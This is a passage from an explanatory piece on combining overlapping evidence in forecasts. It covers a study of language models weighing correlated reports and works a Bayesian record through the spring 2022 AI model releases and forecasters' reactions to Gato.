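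Subtraction needs the most information, because it requires a reasonable estimate of the shared forecast and some confidence that the remaining evidence is separate. If the private evidence also overlaps, n is too large a multiplier, and the right one is usually between 1 and n. Someone who knows nothing about where the forecasts came from should probably stay close to the average, because asking more people can't by itself push an average to 99%.

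### Language models that summarise evidence

Forecasters increasingly ask a language model to read many articles and weigh their combined evidence. Many of those articles will share a source, so an obvious precaution is to tell the model to count each source once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether this helps.

One study uses 2,976 small puzzles. Each has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each produce three reports about it. Any one report is right 65% of the time. The puzzles differ in how strongly reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together, measured as a correlation. The prompt gives the model this setup, including the correlation and the prior, so the correct probability can be calculated exactly for every puzzle.

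Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as 3 independent reports when the correlation between them is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when it is 1. The formula for the effective number of observations would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle two, because it was made for measurements, not yes-or-no reports. Counting each source once is exactly right only when the reports are copies, and otherwise discards evidence.

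The instruction told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues then measured separately whether the model's answer was within 0.1 percentage points of what this rule implies, and whether the instruction brought the model closer to the correct probability. The gain is the fall in average squared error compared with no instruction, so a positive gain is an improvement.

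| Model | Answers matching the rule, out of 744, at correlation 0 | Gain at correlation 0 | Gain at correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.0295 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.0140 | about +0.003 |

When the reports were independent (correlation 0), the models that followed the instruction most closely lost the most accuracy. Opus and Sol had answered almost exactly correctly without it, and following it introduced a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku did double-count, treating three reports that were effectively copies as worth about 2.9 reports instead of 1. The instruction cut its typical error in that case from about 18 points to 3, but made its answers worse when the reports were independent.

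Following the rule explains little of Luna's improvement. Luna tended to repeat the prior, and 164 of its 165 matches with the rule's answer came in puzzles where that answer was the prior anyway. The instruction led it to use the reports a bit more. Ranking the four models only by how often they followed the rule would have put them in the reverse order of how much the rule helped them.

A gentler note told models that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both over- and under-counting. It did almost no harm, with a loss of at most 0.0002 for any of the four models. But it helped Haiku much less when the reports were copies, with a gain of 0.0027 compared with 0.0302.

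These puzzles are much easier than real forecasting because they state the correlation, which a forecaster's sources don't. In a smaller exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words. Opus matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, although both had matched it in all 998 with the figures. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the models no longer had the figures they needed to calculate the answer. Shao and colleagues also cite two studies in which language models could recognise that evidence had a common origin but did not use that fact properly, much like the people with the two doctors.

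A forecaster can test the instruction before relying on it. The test uses questions whose answers are now known. A model gets the evidence with and without the instruction, and the forecaster compares the average squared distance between its probabilities and what happened. The result applies only to that model and prompt, so a new version of either needs a new test. Asking several models adds less than it seems to, since the nine in Kohli's study were worth only about two independent votes.

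### Collecting forecasts in practice

The easiest precaution is to collect reasons before probabilities. Each person lists the evidence that moved them and where it came from, and someone merges the lists and removes duplicates. If three people cite the four-month doubling time for AI time horizons, it goes on the list once, since all three rely on METR's tests. Everyone then makes a forecast from the merged list alone, which gives the number to subtract. Only after that do they give their full forecasts. Listing the evidence also makes the overlap easy to see, which is what helped most in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments.

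Forecasters should write down their own number before looking at the community's figure on a forecasting site. The community has read the same papers, and once forecasters have seen its median, it is hard for them to work out what they would have said without it. They can look afterwards, because a forecaster who is at 60% when a thousand people are at 30% may well be missing something.

A forecaster who revises her forecast after hearing someone else's should record how much of the change is deference. Suppose Ruth and Hugo start at 60% and 67%, compare notes, and both correctly move to 75%. Ines hears 75% from each, knows that the papers alone justify 50%, and applies the subtraction formula. She gets 90%, which is too high because each forecast now includes the other's private evidence and she counts it twice. If Ruth had written "60% on my own evidence, 75% after hearing Hugo", and Hugo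 had left a similar note, Ines could have used their original forecasts in the formula and got 75%.

Readers can use the same note to tell a revision based on evidence from one based on trust. If Hugo explained what he had learned about data centres, Ruth can weigh that evidence herself, and it goes on the common list. If she raised her forecast only because she trusts Hugo, her new number adds no evidence for anyone who has already asked him. Kokotajlo is on record as deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt on his five-month doubling time, so readers who also consult those two know to give his figure less weight as a separate opinion.

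## A complete example from the generative models of spring 2022

Between March and June 2022, DeepMind, Google and OpenAI released seven models that led many people to shorten their timelines. These models make a good example because the papers are public and several people wrote down their reactions within days. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on when the first "weakly general AI" would appear. To qualify, a single system has to handle language tasks and play a computer game. A forecaster can turn this into a yes-or-no claim, that a qualifying system will exist by the end of 2030, and record a starting probability of 20%.

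### What each model showed

- Chinchilla (DeepMind, March): this is the smaller language model, described earlier, that beat Gopher by training on more text with the same compute. In tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, it also beat GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks.
- PaLM (Google, April): this language model was about three times the size of GPT-3. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe it as a generalist that learns hundreds of text tasks from a few examples.
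- DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April): it draws pictures from written descriptions. The first DALL-E, from January 2021, produced a picture as a grid of 1,024 tokens, one after another, much as GPT-3 writes text. DALL-E 2 instead uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.
- Flamingo (DeepMind, April): it answers questions about images and videos. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, gave it 32 examples of each task in its prompt. On 6 of 16 tasks it beat the best models that had trained specifically for the task, usually on thousands of examples.
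- Gato (DeepMind, May): one network with 1.2 billion parameters chats, captions images, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.
- Imagen (Google, May): this is another diffusion model for pictures. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that enlarging the part that reads the description improved the pictures much more than enlarging the part that draws them.
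- Parti (Google, June): Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, trained four sizes of one picture model, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the pictures kept getting better.

The picture models can be compared by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. DALL-E scored 17.89, DALL-E 2 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and Parti 7.23. The difference between Imagen and Parti is too small to be useful to a forecaster. By default, Parti generated 16 pictures for each description and used another model to rank them, while Imagen's pictures were random samples. A commenter on *Google’s new text-to-image model* also noticed that Google had published no direct comparison of the two.

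### What the models shared

The clearest overlap is between Chinchilla and Flamingo, because Flamingo contains Chinchilla. Alayrac and colleagues took Chinchilla models with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters, froze them so that further training could not change them, and added layers that feed in information from images. Flamingo's language ability therefore comes from Chinchilla. The new finding is that added layers can let a frozen text model use images.

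Gato and Flamingo both trained on ALIGN, a set of 1.8 billion captioned images, and on two other collections of images and text that DeepMind had assembled. Gato also used MassiveText, the text collection used to train Gopher. But these four datasets supplied only about 12% of Gato's training examples, while records of software agents playing games and controlling real or simulated robots supplied 85%. Gato is therefore more independent of Flamingo than a list of shared datasets suggests.

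Imagen encodes text descriptions with T5-XXL, a frozen language model trained only on text. Like Flamingo, it showed that a good text model is useful for image tasks. Parti copied the two-stage design of the first DALL-E, which turns images into tokens and trains a transformer to predict them. Some of Parti's training data was a filtered subset of ALIGN.

Six of the seven models came from Google or DeepMind, which had the same parent company, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as confirmation from six rivals. Gato was the only one of the seven that could play games, which the Metaculus question requires.

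### A written record

The record has one row per result, in order of release. The prior expectation is the chance the forecaster gave, just before the release, to a result at least this good. All the numbers are illustrative and were chosen with hindsight.

| Result | Prior expectation | What it shares with earlier results | Likelihood ratio given earlier rows | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
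| Starting point | | | | 20% |
| Chinchilla | 22% | Architecture and compute budget of Gopher | 1.5 | 27% |
| PaLM | 79% | Same kind of model as GPT-3, but larger | 1.2 | 31% |
| DALL-E 2 | 82% | Same task as DALL-E | 1.1 | 33% |
| Flamingo | 81% | Contains Chinchilla | 1.05 | 34% |
| Gato | 44% | Some of Flamingo's data | 1.3 | 40% |
| Imagen | 80% | Same task and general method as DALL-E 2 | 1 | 40% |
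| Parti | 85% | Design of DALL-E, part of ALIGN | 1 | 40% |

Together, the seven ratios multiply the odds by 2.7, from 1 to 4 up to about 0.68 to 1.

Chinchilla gets the largest ratio because it was a surprise and because the question is about performance by a date, so a way to reach the same performance with less compute can only make the claim more likely. The forecaster gave such a large gain in efficiency a 30% chance if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false. The ratio is no higher because a gain this large could also occur in a future where weakly general AI arrives in 2035.

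PaLM's success was 90% likely if the claim was true and 75% likely if it was false. It showed that language models kept improving beyond GPT-3's size, but few people had expected otherwise. Some readers also saw signs of deliberate reasoning in PaLM that smaller models lacked, which could matter for the language tasks. But Chinchilla had just shown that training such a large model on so little text wasted compute.

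For DALL-E 2 the two chances were 88% and 80%. The question doesn't require a system to draw, so better pictures are only indirect evidence, suggesting that the same general methods work on new kinds of data. For Flamingo the chances were 84% and 80%. They were this close because the forecaster had already counted Chinchilla, the language model Flamingo uses. Someone who had never heard of Chinchilla would have learned much more from Flamingo.

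Gato's ratio depends on how likely it was that anyone would try to combine language with games. A qualifying system could be technically possible by 2030 and still not exist because nobody had tried to build it. Suppose the forecaster gave a 76% chance that somebody would try in time, and a 45% chance that the attempt would then meet the standard. The product is 34%, the figure in the row before Gato. Gato raises the 76% to 90%, which brings the product to 40%. The chance of an attempt stays below 100% because a single research project doesn't guarantee that a developer will do the same with a much stronger model.

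The 45% stays where it was because Gato's performance was not impressive. It learned mostly by imitating specialist agents, and Reed and colleagues say that its conversation was often superficial or wrong. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari managed 44. (They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.)

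Imagen and Parti get a ratio of 1 because, after DALL-E 2, another improvement in pictures was about equally likely whether the claim was true or false. Parti's command of language was also patchy. Asked for a plate with no bananas and a glass without orange juice, it drew the bananas and the juice. A ratio of 1.01 might be more exact, but it would add only a quarter of a percentage point per model. For a forecast about when AI will replace commercial illustrators, these two rows would be among the most important.

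### Four checks on the record

The forecaster can start by changing the order of the rows, which should change the separate ratios but not the final probability. Suppose Flamingo had come out first, before anyone outside DeepMind knew about Chinchilla. Its ratio might then have been 1.4, since readers would have learned about the better language model and its new use at the same time. The two models' ratios multiply to 1.575 in the record, so Chinchilla's ratio would now be only 1.125. A forecaster who still gave Chinchilla 1.5 would be counting it twice and would finish at 47% instead of 40%.

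Next, the forecaster can delete one row at a time to see how much the forecast depends on it. Without Gato the forecast falls from 40% to 34%, and no other model in the list can supply the missing evidence. Without Chinchilla it falls only to 38%, because Flamingo would have revealed much of the same information if Chinchilla had never been announced, so Flamingo's ratio rises to 1.4. Dividing the odds by Chinchilla's 1.5 without raising Flamingo's ratio would give 31%, which overstates the loss. The forecast therefore depends most on Gato, and the forecaster should spend more time on that row than on the others. A ratio of 1 for Gato would give a forecast of 34%, and a ratio of 2 would give 51%.

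A third check is to recompute the forecast with no dependence and with complete dependence. If all seven results were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, the odds would rise 17-fold and the forecast would be 81%. If all seven were the same observation in different forms, 1.5 would apply only once and the forecast would be 27%. Both answers are wrong here, because Flamingo can't be independent of a model it contains, and Gato combined language and games, which no earlier result had done. The 54-point gap shows how much the forecast depends on judgements about overlap. In the record, the seven results count for about as much as two and a half independent ones at 1.5 each.

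The forecaster should also check whether there is a ceiling on the combined effect of these results. In the earlier common-cause example, scaling results could at most double the odds, however many there were. The first four rows here multiply the odds by 2.08. If the same limit applied, the forecaster could keep that figure only by arguing that Chinchilla showed more than that scaling keeps working. That argument is reasonable, because Chinchilla also showed a more compute-efficient way to scale. Otherwise, the forecaster should lower the four ratios until their product is 2, which would make the final forecast 39%. This correction is small, but it would have been large if all four ratios had been 1.5.

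The last check is whether the revisions always go in one direction. Five rows raise the forecast and none lowers it. The forecaster's prior expectations implied about a 5% chance that all five results would be at least this good, mostly because Chinchilla and Gato were unexpected. This could be luck, but selective publication also tends to push a record like this upwards, and nobody adds a row when a result fails to appear. For example, if the spring had ended without anything like Gato, the forecast should have dropped from 34% to 29%.

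The papers report some bad results that the record leaves out. Reed and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of task helps with another. They kept four tasks out of the training data of a smaller version of Gato, then retrained it on each. Earlier training on text and images alone gave no benefit on one simulated control task and made performance worse on another. On an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best. Earlier training on images did help with a navigation game, perhaps because its scenes look fairly natural. Flamingo also had an odd result on a test of recognising hateful memes. With no examples in the prompt, the largest version scored 46.4 and the middle-sized one 57.0, although the largest was ahead when the prompt included examples.

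A forecaster who expected much more transfer between tasks could add a row for Gato's results with a ratio of 0.9, which would lower the forecast to 38%. Someone who expected little transfer from such a small model has no reason to add the row.

### How people reacted to Gato

When DALL-E appeared in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo called it cool but not very surprising after GPT-3 and Image GPT, an earlier OpenAI model that completed pictures pixel by pixel. He wanted to see a bigger version to learn how much scale would help. He also thought Gato was about what past progress should have led people to expect. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), he added that Gato "just put together components that were already published", and that Metaculus forecasts should have moved earlier.

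A ratio near 1 is correct for someone who already expected a system like Gato. Kokotajlo's remark about DALL-E is some evidence that he did expect such things, because he made it more than a year before Gato. But he was commenting on a result he had already seen, and he gave no probability for what would come next.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw no reason to revise either. He pointed out that a tenth of a 1.2-billion-parameter network could be used for each kind of task, and 100 million parameters were plenty for many of them. He was therefore not surprised that one network could be trained on many tasks. He would have been more interested in a new ability that came from combining them, such as a robot following an arrow drawn on a photograph. He also expected separate models that use one another as tools to be more useful, at least for a while.

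Shah wanted to know when AI would become dangerous, and that hardly depends on whether one network or several do the work. The Metaculus rules require a single system, so the distinction matters a great deal there. He could therefore give Gato a ratio of 1 on his own question and 1.3 on the Metaculus question without contradicting himself.

Another commenter in the same discussion revised their view slightly. Researchers had once struggled to train one network on several Atari games, because learning one game made it worse at the others. Less than four years before Gato, playing 57 of them with a single network counted as a triumph, even with mediocre scores. The commenter had been unsure whether training on many kinds of data would need another major advance, and Gato removed some of that doubt. Shah replied that he had already lost this doubt because of earlier large models. He blamed the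 old failures on games that were too repetitive to teach a network anything general. Both reactions are reasonable, because only the commenter still had the doubt when Gato came out.

A machine-learning researcher was much less impressed, objecting that Gato had mostly copied the behaviour of other models that were already good at their tasks. Anyone with a new task to solve could start from the most similar of those models and skip Gato. One reply was that some of the training data came from people, and that the original models might not be available or suitable for the new task. Even if the objection is right, Gato is still evidence that somebody is willing to build such a system, so the objection affects only the 45% in the two-step calculation, which Gato had left unchanged anyway.

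This willingness changed David Johnston's forecast on the Metaculus question. He had mainly doubted whether anyone would find it worthwhile to put language and games into one system, and he thought developers might have the necessary abilities for years before somebody combined them. After Gato, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

The two-step calculation shows how one paper can justify a revision as large as eight years. Suppose Johnston gave a 50% chance that somebody would build the system in time, and a 70% chance that it would then succeed by 2030. His forecast for 2030 would have been 35%. If Gato raised the 50% to 90%, the forecast would become 63%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. The forecaster in the record used 1.3 because they had less doubt to begin with that somebody would build the system in time.

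There are two reasons for caution. Johnston described his doubt after he had revised his forecast, so readers have to trust his memory of it. He also said he tended to defer somewhat to the Metaculus community, whose median had been 2042 when his was 2034, so his forecast is not fully independent of theirs.

### Metaculus and Yudkowsky

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Metaculus community moved its date about five years earlier by 18 April, and about another five years earlier by 12 May. The April move followed Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, and the May move came with the news of Gato. In the record, the three earlier models nearly double the odds, while Gato multiplies them by only 1.3. Odds don't convert neatly into years, but these figures suggest that the second move should have been smaller than the first unless many forecasters shared Johnston's doubt. The second move may also have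 been larger because forecasters deferred to others who were moving.

Yudkowsky said that the evidence had not changed his view at all. He described the community's revisions as "excruciatingly predictable" and wondered why people had needed an obvious push to reach conclusions they could have worked out earlier. Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus had been slow.

The post by Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no recorded forecast to compare with the community's. Jotto999 wanted forecasts that people register in advance, state precisely enough to settle, express as probabilities and make often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had explained that he thought naming particular years was harmful, and that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. (Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had never actually claimed a great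 track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".)

Yudkowsky's reaction would be right if he had already given these results a high probability, but nobody can check whether he had. "Well before 2050" could mean a median of 2027 or 2043, and someone with a median of 2043 should probably have learned something from Chinchilla. Kokotajlo's and Shah's reactions are also hard to check, but less so, because both explained which earlier results had led them to expect Gato, and readers can examine those reasons.

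The charge that Metaculus was predictable is also weaker than it sounds. If the community were equally likely to move in either direction, then half the time a second large move would be in the same direction as the first. The rule against predictable revisions doesn't apply to medians anyway, as explained earlier. A commenter suggested a more ordinary cause, that nearly all the forecasters are unpaid volunteers who don't update every question promptly. A median that includes old forecasts will lag behind the news even if each forecast was sensible when it was made.

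Yudkowsky later claimed some credit, because in April he had suggested asking Metaculus what its own forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again. The same commenter replied that this was too easy a prediction. To show why, the commenter gave an 80% chance that the median on Metaculus's general AI question would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038. (These dates are probably for a harder Metaculus question than the one in the record, because two five-year moves from 2042 would already have brought the easier one to about 2032.)

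These swings show how unstable the community's opinion was, but they don't show who was right about Gato. If the median moves towards someone's view, other forecasters agree with that person more than before, and the median may move away again two months later. Yudkowsky took the May move as a sign that his own position had not been extreme enough. This treats other people's forecasts as the outcome, but only a system that passes the required tests can settle the question.

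Once the answer is known, the forecaster can score each forecast by its squared error, where lower is better.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Score if a qualifying system exists | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, no revision | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40%, the record | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 81%, seven independent results | 0.04 | 0.66 |

If a qualifying system exists by then, the forecaster who counted the same evidence several times will get the best score of the three. A bad method can easily score well on one question, so a forecaster should keep a record like this for many questions and compare the average scores.
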